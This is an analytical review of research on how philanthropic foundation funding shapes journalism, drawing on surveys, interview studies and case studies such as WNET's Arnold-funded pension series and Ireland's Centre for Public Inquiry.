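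Funders and nonprofits disagree more sharply about edits. NORC asked the 35 funders who had not answered "never" how often newsrooms changed stories because of their comments. About half (18) said this happened at least sometimes, including six who said often or almost always. Among the nonprofits, 70% said they never made such changes, 23% said no funder had ever asked, 5% said "hardly ever" and fewer than 1% said "only sometimes".

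The 18 funders are only about one in seven of those surveyed, and many funders who see drafts say they comment only on serious problems. Some of the changes could have been factual corrections. Rosenstiel and colleagues, who found a similar gap in 2015, suggested that funders may think they are having input while editors tell themselves they will ignore the advice. Even so, these answers suggest that funders sometimes cross the firewall.

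Funders and nonprofits now largely agree about how often they discuss forthcoming work. In 2023, 9% of funders said they usually discussed specific stories or the problems the reporting might expose, and 7% of nonprofits said something similar. In 2015, the figures were 23% of funders and 8% of nonprofits, among those who answered. Funders may have become more careful, but the 2023 survey also let them answer that it depended on the grantee or topic, and 13% chose that option.

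### Offers to pay for specific stories

A foundation comes closer to assigning a story when it proposes an investigation than when it pays for a beat. By 2023, 106 of the nonprofits surveyed had received an offer to fund an investigation the funder had proposed, and 73 had accepted. Among the for-profit outlets, 38 had received such an offer and 30 had accepted. About a quarter of all the nonprofits surveyed, and a slightly smaller share of the for-profits, had taken money for stories that a funder wanted.

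Of the 29 nonprofits that refused funding, 45% said they never took money for specific stories, and 28% said the funder advocated so strongly on the issue that the grant felt like a conflict of interest.

Such offers seem to have become less common at nonprofits, though the fall is smaller if one includes outlets that skipped the question in 2015, when the figure was 41%. Preston and colleagues also report a steep fall at for-profit outlets, from about half to 28%, but the two surveys asked different questions. In 2015 the American Press Institute asked commercial outlets about offers of funding or partnership from any nonprofit, including universities and other newsrooms. In 2023 NORC asked only about foundations offering money.

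Newsrooms' reasons for accepting a grant give some idea of what they would have done without it. In results published by Media Impact Funders and the Lenfest Institute (2023), two-thirds of the nonprofits that accepted said the project was already on their list, compared with only 40% of for-profit outlets. Among the for-profits, 43% said the project had not been on their list but struck them as worthwhile. Newsrooms could give two reasons, and only 30 for-profit outlets answered. Still, at a fair number of the for-profits, the funder seems to have suggested a story the editors had not planned.

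### Disclosure at nonprofit and for-profit outlets

More nonprofits have disclosure policies than in 2015, but fewer name all their donors. INN's $5,000 rule may explain both trends, because a newsroom that follows it has a policy but can leave out smaller donors. Many newsrooms that published partial lists used that threshold. Public broadcasters disclose less than other nonprofits, with 11% naming all their donors and 29% naming none. Excluding public broadcasters raises the share of nonprofits with full lists to only about 37%.

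For-profit outlets are much less open. Preston and colleagues found that only 14% name all their donors, 37% name none, and 72% have no published policy on the subject. Among outlets less than 15 years old, 23% have a policy, compared with less than 10% of older companies. Preston and colleagues point out that commercial papers never needed to disclose their advertisers, because readers could see the advertisements. Readers can't see grants unless a newspaper chooses to disclose them. The American Press Institute designed its newsroom guidelines so that commercial outlets could easily adopt them, but Preston and colleagues found little adoption outside INN's membership.

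Nonprofit newsrooms were also more likely than for-profits to disclose funding when they wrote about their funders. In 2023, 45% of nonprofits and 28% of for-profits had published a story about a funder or partner. Of those, 71% of the nonprofits and 44% of the for-profits said they had mentioned the funding, while 23% of the for-profits had not mentioned it at all. Readers most need this information in stories about a funder, and a sentence in the article serves them better than a general donor page.

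Donor-advised funds make full disclosure harder even for newsrooms that want it, because the charity that manages the fund may not pass on the donor's name. Three-quarters of nonprofits had received money from such funds by 2023, up from 56% in 2015. Only 22% of these recipients named both the fund and the donor, down from 40%, while 21% named neither. NORC had added "other" as an answer option, and 24% chose it, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Preston and colleagues note that INN members have to find out who the donor is to comply with the $5,000 rule. They also stress that many people use these funds for convenience, and that community foundations use them to pool small local gifts.

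The share of funders that publish every news grant and its amount was 57% in 2023, down from 91%, and another 16% published names without amounts. Some of the fall may reflect the larger number of community foundations in the sample. The drop in funders that require newsrooms to disclose their grants is also uncertain, because NORC let funders answer that they ask for acknowledgement without requiring it, and 16% did.

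### How far to trust the answers

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest of its kind. The Local News Initiative's *Big donors get blinkered view of local journalism crisis* (2026) still uses a 2023 survey for its figures on funders' plans. NORC finished the survey in July 2023, before Press Forward launched, so none of the answers reflect that fund's grants.

Foundations and their associations paid for both surveys. The Knight and Gates foundations funded the first. The second was funded in part by the Lenfest Institute, Media Impact Funders, the MacArthur Foundation and Arnold Ventures, and its lead author, Jennifer Preston, was a consultant to Media Impact Funders and a former vice president of Knight. The results don't seem slanted in the funders' favor, since the funders' own answers about drafts and edits were less reassuring than the newsrooms' answers. Sponsorship may have influenced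 the choice of questions more than the results. NORC asked how many grants led to another, but it didn't ask funders why they ended the others, or ask newsrooms whether they had ever lost a grant after publishing something the funder disliked.

NORC sent its newsroom surveys to leaders, who have a stake in the answers. An editor who said a funder reads drafts might be admitting a breach of the newsroom's own posted policy. But an editor would probably remember sending a funder a draft, and even if a few concealed it, the 92% figure is probably close to the truth for newsrooms like those surveyed.

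Answers about less direct influence deserve less confidence. Three-quarters of nonprofits said they had never considered their funders' interests when making decisions. Nineteen percent said they had increased coverage of a subject to suit a funder's interests, but only 1%, or about three newsrooms, said they had avoided issues that might conflict with a funder's other activities. At for-profit outlets, the figures were 10% and 4%.

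Editors can remember stories they added more easily than stories nobody proposed. If an editor learns that foundations pay for reporting on prisons but not on buses, she may stop suggesting bus stories without thinking of any particular funder. She could then honestly answer that she had never considered funders' interests in her decisions. The 1% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often newsrooms avoid a subject.

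## Interviews: what journalists and funders say happens

An interviewer can ask an editor about things a survey would probably miss, such as where her recent story ideas came from and which ones she dropped. Interviews are good evidence of how pressure from funders works, because a reporter can describe what a funder asked for and what she did differently as a result. They can't show how much coverage changed, and the journalists who agree to talk may not be typical.

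One of the largest sets of interviews comes from a 2019 study of nonprofit international news, for which Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright spoke to 74 journalists and foundation representatives. Scott summarised the results in *How Foundation Funding Is Shifting International News*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The researchers found that foundations generally have good reason not to interfere with stories, since doing so would damage the reputation of the outlets they support. A foundation that wants health ministers to read about malaria gains little from articles that the ministers dismiss as advertising. One editor said funders had been very clear that they did not want to direct coverage.

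But the researchers concluded that foundations were changing international journalism, mostly without meaning to. The money affected how journalists spent their time, what kind of story they valued and which themes they covered.

### The work of winning a grant

Foundations rarely invite open applications for international journalism because they want to avoid setting an outlet's agenda. Instead, journalists and foundation staff get to know each other over months and look for common interests, a process Scott calls "courting". The outlet has to stay visible, so it sends people to conferences and keeps in touch with several foundations, any of which may give it nothing. This takes time and money away from reporting, and the researchers concluded that outlets published less as a result.

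The International Reporting Project, which funded reporting trips, closed in early 2018. Its former deputy director, Glendora Meikle, told the researchers that the project's preference for spending its money on reporting contributed directly to the closure. To compete for grants, it would have needed a new website costing tens of thousands of dollars, and flights and hotels for the conferences that its rivals and potential funders attended. The project may have had other problems, but an outlet the size of The Guardian could bear these costs more easily.

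Funders in the Netherlands describe a similar process. *If We Don't Take the Risk, Who Else Would?* (Van 't Hof and Deuze, 2025) reports 18 interviews from 2021 with representatives of Dutch foundations, some of which distribute government money. Many of the private foundations look for projects themselves, for instance at a European conference for investigative reporters, partly because they have particular goals and partly because they have too few staff to read many applications. Several interviewees named the same small news organisation as one they loved to work with.

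A programme officer with little time may return to a newsroom she already knows, which helps to explain why grant records show so much money going to so few outlets.

Even an open call for applications creates extra work. The European Journalism Centre, an intermediary, says that proposal writing, budgeting, accounting and impact reporting are outside a typical journalist's skills. It assumes that a great many journalists give up when they see the forms, but gives no figure. According to Lincoln, Meredith Clark and Tracie Powell found that grant requirements added to the burden on American news organisations founded by people of colour, and that the money was often too little to meet their communities' needs.

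### How impact reporting affects the choice of stories

According to Scott, most foundations that support international journalism ask outlets for evidence of impact, which encourages outlets to choose stories likely to have an impact. Interviewees generally took these to be long, explanatory pieces on subjects outside the day's news, written for specialists and policymakers. The director of one intermediary advised grantees that long articles with a "shelf life" appeal more to philanthropists than breaking news does.

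Suppose a reporter can spend a month covering an election or explaining why a country pays too much for vaccines. Far more people might read about the election, but if a health official cites the vaccine article in a meeting, the outlet can include that in its report to the foundation.

In an earlier survey of research on development news, Bunce expected impact reporting to favour small problems over large ones because progress on them is easier to demonstrate. A reporter seeking a grant might pitch a story about one village's broken well instead of one about the national water ministry. Bunce also expected outlets to send reporters to panels and conferences to build relationships with policymakers and give their articles more influence. Those reporters would be working alongside the aid officials whose programmes they might need to criticise.

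The Gates-funded programme that required projects to have a goal had supported more than 82 of them when Bunce wrote in 2016, with an average grant of about €18,000. Few commercial outlets could spend that much on a development story. Bunce concluded that some of the most sophisticated storytelling about development therefore reflected the foundation's advocacy aims. Heba Aly, then managing editor of the humanitarian news service IRIN, complained that many donors would pay for development stories only if they had an "inspiring hero or flashy solutions", such as an app for refugees.

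Bunce's article combines a literature review with a short case study of the Gates Foundation, so it is better evidence of what the foundation asked for than of what reporters did. Scott and colleagues' interviews support the claim about longer, more explanatory stories, but they don't establish that reporters chose smaller problems.

Impact reporting also takes up reporters' time. Ferrucci and Nelson (2019), in *The New Advertisers*, quote an American journalist whose grant required a written account of the "results" of the work. The foundation employees they interviewed worried instead that newsrooms were more likely to report successes than failures for fear of losing their next grant. If so, foundations may be choosing what to fund next based on reports that leave out much of what went wrong.

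Some funders also want newsrooms to become financially independent, which can conflict with impact. Rodney Benson, whose work Lincoln reviews, calls this a Catch-22. A newsroom reaches the most people by giving its articles away, but it may need to charge for them to survive without grants.

### How coverage narrows towards funded themes

Foundations most often support international journalism by paying for coverage of a theme, such as global development or modern slavery. Scott explains that these grants suit both sides. Journalists can say they are independent because they choose the stories within the theme, and foundations can say they are helping to bring about change in a field they care about.

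Grants for specific topics become a problem when outlets have few other sources of money. An outlet funded almost entirely by grants to cover health and slavery has nobody to cover a trade dispute. One journalist told the researchers that external funding had led the newsroom to think of its coverage as "separate projects".

Scott found that funded outlets were also more likely to frame the events they covered in ways that fitted their themes. After a flood, for example, a reporter on a global health grant might write mainly about cholera and one on a trafficking grant about gangs preying on displaced families, but neither would have much reason to ask why the river defences failed.

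Scott and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in this narrowing. Themes can bring steadier coverage of subjects such as migration, which other outlets take up only in a crisis, but they may also confine international news to specialists who already care about the theme. The researchers were most troubled that a handful of foundations, rather than journalists, were shaping the field.

Funders can have preferences about the type of journalism as well as the theme. One Dutch foundation told van 't Hof and Deuze that it had planned to support a local press bureau for everyday reporting, hoping this would lead to investigations. The local government refused to contribute because it thought the region already had enough daily news. It agreed to pay when the foundation proposed investigative journalism instead.

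### Expectations about methods in American newsrooms

Ferrucci and Nelson conclude that foundation money often depends on editorial influence. Between 2015 and 2018, Ferrucci conducted phone interviews with 37 full-time journalists from 30 American nonprofit newsrooms that began online. He then interviewed seven employees of five foundations. The influence they described mainly concerned methods, so the conclusion conflicts less with Scott and colleagues' findings than it first seems to. In a summary for Columbia Journalism Review, Nelson and Ferrucci wrote that the funding had not pushed journalists to pursue or avoid specific topics.

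All but one of the journalists mentioned grants whose funders expected them to use a particular technology. One recalled that for a while foundations would pay anyone who promised to use virtual reality. When such a grant ended, the newsroom could be left with staff trained in a tool it could no longer afford, and the foundation would have moved on to something newer.

Most of the journalists and all of the foundation employees also said funders were prioritising audience engagement, which in practice often meant asking readers what reporters should cover. One reporter said editors used an engagement platform more than they needed to, to justify having it, though the reporter had written some "great stories" that way. An employee of a foundation that helped newsrooms pay for the platform admitted having no idea whether it worked.

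Grants could also involve promotional work. Journalists had to describe their funded projects in trade magazines, at conferences or on the foundation's website, and one complained of becoming the foundation's "PR man". One foundation employee said the foundation needed to "boast about what we're funding" to stay relevant. Other employees saw the publicity as a way to share lessons with the rest of the industry.

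Funding a newsroom's methods can also affect its choice of topics. If a grant pays for a platform that collects readers' questions, and reporters answer those questions, the grant has affected which stories they write, even though the foundation didn't choose the subjects. A reporter who spends an afternoon engaging with readers also has less time for other work.

The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the difference between Ferrucci's findings and those of Scott and colleagues. The foundations in Ferrucci's interviews included Knight and the Democracy Fund, which support journalism itself, whereas Scott and colleagues studied a field in which most grants are for coverage of a particular theme. The American journalists' reports of feeling no pressure over topics are therefore weak evidence about funders such as the Gates Foundation.

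Ferrucci and Nelson overstate their evidence when they write that a firewall between foundations and newsrooms "has yet to materialize". Many American nonprofits had firewall policies in writing by then, though these usually don't cover a funder who wants the newsroom to adopt a new tool.

Ferrucci and Nelson also suggest that foundations arguably have more control over news production than advertisers ever did, but they did not study advertisers. They trust their interviewees' judgement partly because the interviewees had worked in journalism both before and after foundation funding, yet the least experienced had been a journalist for only seven months. They acknowledge that the study describes journalists' perceptions and cannot show how closely these match reality.

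### The Mail & Guardian's health desk

Newsrooms in poorer countries often have fewer alternatives to foundation money. Schiffrin (2017) studied them in *Same Beds, Different Dreams?*, using 52 interviews and 49 surveys collected between autumn 2015 and spring 2016. The surveys came from 25 grantees, 13 intermediaries and 11 foundations. Schiffrin's team travelled to Colombia, Mexico, Uganda and South Africa and spoke to people elsewhere over Skype. No foundation paid for the research, though Schiffrin sat on an advisory board at the Open Society Foundations, which fund journalism.

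Schiffrin's main example is the Mail & Guardian, a leading South African newspaper. In 2011 it could afford only a part-time health reporter, Mia Malan, whom it paid a retainer. Malan and the editor-in-chief, Nic Dawes, wanted a proper health desk and spent two years looking for somebody to pay for it.

The German government was the first funder, and its money allowed Malan to start a desk called Bhekisisa in January 2013 with two junior reporters. In 2015 the Gates Foundation contributed $500,000, and Bhekisisa became the paper's largest editorial section, with ten freelancers across Africa and more staff than the politics desk.

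The newspaper had to spend the Gates money on health, extend its coverage to other African countries and practise "solutions-based journalism", which describes attempts to solve a problem and assesses whether they worked. Malan didn't see these conditions as an imposition. She told Schiffrin that "both parties were interested from the start" and that it was more a matter of the newspaper building a relationship with Gates to see whether they shared goals.

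On this account, the newspaper sought the foundation's funding. The desk was running two years before the Gates grant, so the foundation can't have given the paper the idea of covering health. This is a clear case of a funder selecting a paper that already covered its cause. Miguel Castro, who worked on media partnerships at the foundation, told Schiffrin that it funded only organisations that shared its mission, sometimes after up to a year of conversations.

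The grant could still have changed the newspaper a great deal. Without it, Bhekisisa might have remained a desk of three, or closed when the German money ran out. An editor given $500,000 to spend freely would probably not have made health a larger section than politics. Schiffrin reports the paper's ambitions for the desk but not what the paper would have done with unrestricted money. Malan, who led the desk, also had good reason to describe the partnership favourably.

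The condition about solutions is harder to judge. Schiffrin classes it as soft pressure because the foundation specified how the paper should cover health, not just that it should. But Malan and Dawes may have wanted to work that way anyway. The condition favoured stories about remedies, as did the stated purpose of the foundation's 2021 grant to Bhekisisa, though such stories can conclude that a remedy failed.

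### Anticipating what funders want

Other grantees told Schiffrin they adapted their plans before a funder asked for anything. Charles Odongtho, who ran a Ugandan organisation that explains parliament to the public, said that when donors cared about accountability, he made sure his proposal emphasised it. He called this "a kind of marketing" and "a subtle consideration". A Central American journalist asked donors about their priorities before pitching them a project.

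No firewall can prevent this, since the funder gives no instruction and may never know what the newsroom would otherwise have proposed. Some of the adaptation may be superficial. A reporter who wants to investigate a road contract can describe the investigation as a story about accountability, or about the UN's development goals, and write the same article. The Dutch funders knew of extreme cases in which freelancers made up a project to get the available money.

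Evelyn Groenink, who worked with African investigative reporters, told Schiffrin that subjects that mattered locally went uncovered when foreign donors hadn't thought of them. She suggested that donors ask journalists what they want to investigate and why it matters.

Bunce's view that journalists absorb a funder's outlook without instruction draws on research going back to the 1950s, which found that reporters pick up their employers' values this way, out of respect for their editors or hope of promotion. It is reasonable to guess that funders have a similar effect, but interviews are a poor way to test this because people can't easily report an influence they haven't noticed. When the media analyst Rick Edmonds asked journalists and editors whether foundations influenced their content, all of them emphatically said no.

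Some grantees told Schiffrin about more direct pressure. One outlet published a story about a development project with a link to an international charity. The next day, the editor said, a rival charity that funded the outlet called to ask why it was advertising other organisations. Grantees also described donors who suggested stories, criticised published ones or pressed them not to cover something. Schiffrin withheld most names and details because the grantees asked for anonymity, so nobody else can check these accounts.

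Funders don't usually seem to have tried to influence coverage. Only 15 of the 25 grantees answered a survey question about whether funders had done so, and four of them said yes. Several editors played down such contact. Enrique Naveda of Plaza Pública in Guatemala said that donors sometimes recommended organisations to talk to, and that he treated these like any other source and often left them out. Another editor attributed a call from the Gates Foundation to one new communications employee, and said it would not have changed the story.

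Poverty makes such requests harder to refuse. Jo Weir, formerly head of journalism training at the Thomson Reuters Foundation, said that donors expected trainees from poor countries to guarantee an article on the subject of the course, which no Reuters journalist would do. Some reporters also earn money from the organisations they cover. In one case Schiffrin found, a journalist who edits a United Nations report may then write about it for a local newspaper. But Wasserman and Gadzekpo point out in *How foreign aid shapes journalism in Africa* that journalists who turn the money down may lose the chance to report independently on powerful people at home.

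### Evidence that newsrooms resist and funders hold back

Some newsrooms resist pressure from donors. In *Nigerian Newspapers* (2018), Mary Myers examined how four major newspapers saw their relationships with foreign donors. According to Lincoln, Myers found that journalists had considerable power in these relationships and could resist donors when necessary. This is evidence that African newsrooms don't simply do as donors tell them. But Myers studied foreign aid in general, not just foundation grants, and a major newspaper can probably refuse money more easily than a website with one donor. José Luis Sanz of El Faro, an investigative outlet in El Salvador, told Schiffrin that his newsroom would part with a donor whose strategy changed rather than change its own priorities.

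The Dutch funders were cautious about their own power. "You constantly have to check your own power," one told van 't Hof and Deuze, adding that people laughed at all the funder's jokes. The funders said they rarely asked for a grant back, even when a project failed completely. They disagreed about how much help to give. Some local foundations offered freelancers coaching, which was sometimes compulsory, and the coach could be the person who decided on grants. Another funder refused to coach anyone, saying that a foundation that did so would become "some kind of editor in chief".

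These are funders' descriptions of themselves, and van 't Hof had once received a journalism grant. In one case from the interviews, a funder sent the same friendly email to many grantees asking for news of their projects. Some replied enthusiastically, while others apologised as if they had been caught out. Van 't Hof and Deuze conclude that journalists who depend on such grants might censor themselves despite the funders' efforts at restraint.

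American local newspapers also give a mostly reassuring account. Ha, Ali and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 funders and five news organisations for their 2024 white paper, *Best Practices in Funded Journalism and Trust in Local News Media*. Journalism Funding Partners, the intermediary for which they prepared the paper, supplied the contacts, so people with bad experiences may be missing. The McClatchy newspaper group also chose one person to speak for its papers instead of letting each newsroom answer, though the researchers did reach a senior director at the Miami Herald.

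Lincoln reports that most of the people Ha and colleagues interviewed said they respected editorial independence, but that they defined it differently. Schiffrin's interviews show how wide the differences can be. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, lets donors choose a subject but not discuss the editing. Premium Times in Nigeria takes money for accountability reporting and tells donors roughly what stories it plans, but doesn't let them dictate how the stories are written. The amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism in South Africa accepts no money for designated subjects.

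Many of the foundations Schiffrin interviewed thought a newsroom was fully independent if they settled the subject beforehand and then left the newsroom alone. The Mail & Guardian's health desk was independent by that definition but not by amaBhungane's. These different definitions may explain some of the gap in the American surveys, where funders reported more involvement in stories than newsrooms did.

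## Disputed grants: public television and nonprofit investigative outlets

When a grant causes a public row, the funder and the newsroom usually have to explain themselves in writing. Their statements often give the amounts and conditions of grants, which people leave out of interviews. Two of the best-documented American disputes involve WNET, a New York public television station that produces programmes for PBS to distribute to local stations nationwide.

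### WNET's pension series

In September 2013 WNET began "Pension Peril", a series on whether American states and cities could afford the pensions they had promised their employees. Some of the reports ran on PBS NewsHour Weekend. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation had given the station $3.5 million for the series. John Arnold, a former Enron trader, was also financing campaigns to cut public pensions.

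The journalist David Sirota revealed the foundation's role on 12 February 2014. His *PBS: Bought and Paid For* accused the broadcasters of presenting benefit cuts as the main answer to states' budget problems while ignoring corporate subsidies that cost far more than the pension shortfalls. One of their reports covered a Californian ballot initiative to cut pensions without mentioning that Arnold was a major backer. The Los Angeles Times column *How PBS sold its soul to a billionaire donor* (2014) argued that the real cause of California's shortfall, which viewers heard nothing about, was that local governments had taken a "holiday" from paying into their pension funds during the stock market boom of the 1990s.

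The foundation replied that WNET had chosen the subject itself and had sought money from several sources. It said that the grant agreement had no provisions on editorial content and that the foundation had never tried to influence the series. But it also quoted the agreement's stated purpose, which was to teach Americans about "looming debt and the tough choices ahead" as pension liabilities threatened to crowd out spending on schools and public safety. The series would focus especially on "leaders confronting the issue head-on".

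That wording presents the cost of pensions as the problem, and politicians who reform them as the people to watch, before any reporting has started. WNET may have supplied this framing. In Sirota's original article, *The Wolf of Sesame Street*, which the Opportunity Institute republished, a foundation spokesperson said that PBS executives had brought the foundation the proposal after learning of its interest in pensions. If the station wrote its pitch to suit a funder known for supporting pension reform, the foundation would not have needed to request the framing.

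Michael Getler, then PBS's ombudsman, wrote in *Tensions Over Pensions* that the segments he saw didn't strike him as biased, though he was no expert and thought that people who followed the issue closely might disagree. He was much more critical of how the funding was disclosed. The programme listed the foundation among its general supporters, but stated that the foundation had paid for the pension reports only in one line at the end of one online transcript.

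Two days after Sirota's article, WNET announced that it would return the money. In a joint statement, WNET and PBS (2014) defended the reporting and cleared the foundation of blame. "We made a mistake, pure and simple," said Stephen Segaller, WNET's head of programming. Roush (2014), in *Public TV station to return grant that funded pension coverage*, cites a New York Times report that the series would go on hiatus without the grant, though the station would still cover pensions.

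The hiatus is good evidence that the grant had increased the amount of pension coverage. It is much less clear whether the grant affected the framing. The omissions that critics listed could have come from the foundation's outlook, the reporters' own views or the short length of television segments. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the series with pension reports that Arnold did not fund.

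### PBS's test for a funder with an interest

The rule that WNET broke applies whether or not a funder influences anything. According to PBS's *Robust Funding Standards Are Essential to Preserving Trust*, PBS rejects a programme if the funder can comment on scripts or rough cuts, approve the experts, direct the conclusions or influence the scheduling. PBS also applies a perception test, rejecting a programme if the audience might reasonably conclude that PBS has compromised its independence.

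Getler judged the Arnold grant by an older and stricter version, PBS's *Perception Test*. Under this test, PBS would refuse money for programmes on current affairs and controversial subjects whenever the funder's interests had a "clear and direct connection" with the subject, even if the funder had obeyed every rule on editorial control. In the document's examples, a charity dedicated to eradicating heart disease could not pay for a programme teaching the public about it, although few people would object to the charity's aims. An oil company could be the only funder of a history of the American presidency, because energy policy would be a minor part of it.

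Under the earlier version of PBS's test, a funder with an interest in a program's subject was sometimes acceptable if it joined neutral funders and paid less than half the cost. It generally had to support a whole series, so that it couldn't pick the episode it cared about. The Arnold Foundation was the only funder of "Pension Peril". The newer version does not automatically rule out interested funders for current affairs programs. PBS weighs several factors, including whether a notice tells viewers that the funder had no editorial role.

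Taken literally, the older test would rule out many ordinary topic grants, and public television accepted some that seem to conflict with it. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Getting Behind the Media*, the media analyst Rick Edmonds describes how the Kaiser Family Foundation, which also produced health policy research, paid for a health reporting unit at PBS's NewsHour. PBS may have seen a foundation that analyses policy as different from a charity with a cause, but viewers might not make that distinction.

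The test also depends on disclosure. As Getler pointed out, WNET had made the foundation's role so hard to find that an average viewer could not have known there was anything to object to.

### David Koch and two documentaries

WNET had faced a similar controversy the year before, over an individual donor. David Koch, an industrialist who financed conservative advocacy groups, had given public television about $23 million and had sat on WNET's board since 2006. In November 2012 the station was due to show *Park Avenue*, Alex Gibney's documentary about inequality in New York. The film, which the Gates Foundation had helped fund, was scathing about Koch.

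Mayer's *A Word from Our Sponsor* (2013), published in The New Yorker, reports that Neal Shapiro, WNET's president, then telephoned Koch and offered him a place in a televised discussion and the chance to send a written response. Shapiro admitted that the call was unusual and that he had made it only to Koch, as a courtesy to a trustee. WNET showed the film in full, then aired a statement from Koch's company calling the film "disappointing and divisive", although neither Koch nor the spokeswoman who wrote the statement had watched it. WNET also replaced the film's introduction with one that called the film "controversial" and "provocative".

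Besides Koch's reply, WNET aired a statement from Senator Charles Schumer, who was not a trustee. His statement, in ITVS's *Park Avenue Response* (2012), disputed a point about his position on a tax loophole. WNET told Getler that nobody had pressed it to add the discussion and that it had also added one after a 2008 film about interrogation. But spokespeople for WNET and PBS conceded to Mayer that running the rebuttals was unprecedented.

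The second documentary never reached public television. In April 2012 ITVS, a mostly publicly funded organisation that finances independent films, recommended giving Tia Lessin and Carl Deal $150,000 for a film about money in politics. Negotiations were almost finished when *Park Avenue* aired. Shapiro, furious that ITVS had not warned him about Gibney's film, threatened to stop carrying ITVS programmes, which would have deprived ITVS of the largest local audience in public television. By then Lessin and Deal had renamed their film *Citizen Koch*. An ITVS vice-president told them the title was "extraordinarily problematic", and ITVS withdrew in April 2013.

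The filmmakers called this censorship. ITVS (2013) replied that early cuts no longer matched the written proposal, that it had kept talking to the filmmakers for months after *Park Avenue*, and that it had never signed a contract. Both accounts have some support. The film had changed to concentrate on a fight over trade unions in Wisconsin. But another ITVS vice-president had praised a rough cut that already carried the new title, and a producer who knew ITVS told Mayer that nobody there had been concerned until Gibney's film was shown.

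In *David Koch and PBS* (2013), Getler found no evidence that Koch had interfered with either film. He suspected self-censorship, which he called "frequently impossible to prove" because proof requires knowing what is in someone's head. An unnamed official told Mayer that ITVS knew WNET would never show *Citizen Koch*, but WNET told Getler that nobody at the station had known the film existed.

If the filmmakers are right, Koch's money affected decisions at ITVS, which got most of its own money from the public, because ITVS was afraid of losing WNET and WNET was afraid of losing Koch. A firewall between ITVS and its own donors would not have prevented this.

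Koch left WNET's board in May 2013. Before *Park Avenue* aired, according to one of Mayer's sources, he had been planning to give at least a seven-figure sum, but he then changed his mind. Neither side would confirm this. WNET may therefore have treated its trustee gently and still lost the donation because it showed the film.

In a 2025 dispute, the funder was the federal government. *Documentary* magazine reported that PBS and WNET had cut material from *Disaster Is My Muse*, a film about the cartoonist Art Spiegelman, and called this part of a pattern of "anticipatory obedience" under President Trump. The alleged motive is much like the one in the *Citizen Koch* case, where the funder was a private donor. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. Stations that lose federal money will depend more on large donors, so they may be less willing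 to offend them.

### An Irish watchdog with one funder

WNET could return $3.5 million and keep operating, but smaller outlets can't always survive the loss of a grant. Browne's *Foundation-Funded Journalism* (2010) compares three outlets that foundations financed in advance. ProPublica started with $30 million from Herb and Marion Sandler, who had run a California financial company, according to a paper published by the Pulitzer Center. Transitions Online, which covers Eastern Europe, got its first money from the Open Society Institute. The third outlet, the Centre for Public Inquiry in Dublin, lasted little more than a year.

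The centre opened in January 2005 to investigate political and corporate corruption. Its director, Frank Connolly, was a journalist who had broken several major corruption stories. Its only funder was Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney, which promised €4 million over five years. The centre hired three researchers and published two reports, one on development opposite a medieval castle and the other on the safety of a gas pipeline. Cullen's *Watching the watchdog* describes a government worried about what might come next, with an election approaching. Mary Harney, who led the smaller governing party, called the idea of such a self-appointed group "absolutely sinister and inappropriate".

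In September 2005 the justice minister, Michael McDowell, showed Feeney material from a police file on Connolly, according to Magill's *Centre for Public Inquiry closes, staff are let go*. McDowell alleged that Connolly had travelled to Colombia in 2001 on a false passport, and later told parliament that the trip was connected to the IRA training guerrillas there. Connolly denied it but would not say where he had been at the time. Prosecutors had decided in 2003 not to charge him, and they never did.

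Atlantic asked the centre's board for an explanation. The board backed its director, and in December the foundation announced that it would stop funding the centre. John Healy, the foundation's chief executive, later rejected the suggestion that the sheer force of political pressure had decided the outcome. He says in Beesley's *Atlantic Philanthropies is on its way to spending itself out of existence* that the allegations were hampering the centre's work and that the centre had not answered them satisfactorily.

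The centre closed without publishing a planned report on property deals in Dublin's docklands, according to The Irish Times' *Centre for Public Inquiry has ceased its work*. Feeney still thought Connolly a "very fine investigative reporter" when he discussed the closure in an interview years later, according to the Irish Examiner's *FARC fallout*.

Neither Healy nor Feeney complained about anything the centre had published. Ministers had no power over its reports, but they could talk to the man who paid for them. A newspaper's owner might also have dismissed an editor facing such allegations, but the paper would normally have kept publishing. The centre might have too, if it had had ten funders instead of one. The effect on coverage is clearer here than at WNET because the expected docklands report never appeared.

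Browne concluded that journalists should be wary of foundation funding as a model for paying for news. In *Philanthropy-Supported Journalism*, Browne (2019) restates the 2010 paper's argument that catering to elites and being unable to offer a critical alternative to commercial news are predictable features of the model rather than failings of it. He also questions whether there is a single public interest that a foundation and a newsroom can both claim to serve. People who wanted public pensions protected, for example, would not have seen the purpose of the Arnold grant as serving their idea of the public interest.

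He also sets out an opposing view. Konieczna and Powers studied the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, a donor-supported network that coordinates investigations across borders. They argue that journalism had become "unmoored from its democratic mission" and that donors' interest in results could help restore it. On this view, a newsroom that openly says it wants to change something is more transparent than one that claims not to care what happens after publication, and it may achieve more. This is a reasonable defence of pursuing impact, but Konieczna and Powers relied on the consortium's work and statements, which can show how its journalists justify what they do but not whether donors have changed what they investigate.

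### A newsroom whose donor faced fraud allegations

The humanitarian news service IRIN belonged to the United Nations until the end of 2014, when the UN's humanitarian office stopped paying for it after a series of arguments over editorial independence. The Jynwel Foundation, run by the Malaysian businessman Jho Low, promised $25 million to replace the UN funding. During 2015, newspapers published increasingly serious allegations that Low had helped misappropriate money from 1MDB, a Malaysian state development company. Low denied any illegal activity.

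For *Foundation-funded Journalism, Philanthrocapitalism and Tainted Donors* (2018), Wright, Scott and Bunce followed IRIN through that year. They conducted 32 interviews, listened to editorial meetings twice a week, read the staff's shared online newsroom and analysed everything IRIN published in English over 13 months. IRIN published no favourable articles about Low or his foundation, and it didn't portray businesses as humanitarian actors more often than before. Its coverage became somewhat more critical of the aid industry, partly, the researchers suggest, because IRIN had started out inside the UN. IRIN didn't cover 1MDB either, but this is weak evidence of donor influence because economic development was outside its subject area.

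The researchers found it more striking that the journalists didn't discuss the allegations with one another in the shared newsroom. It contained 295,000 words of messages, many of them about the nature and purpose of humanitarian work, and none mentioned the allegations. Several journalists admitted in interviews that they were uneasy. They regarded funding as the managers' business, and since nobody interfered with their stories, they tended to see no conflict of interest. Staff may have talked more freely in private messages, which the researchers couldn't read.

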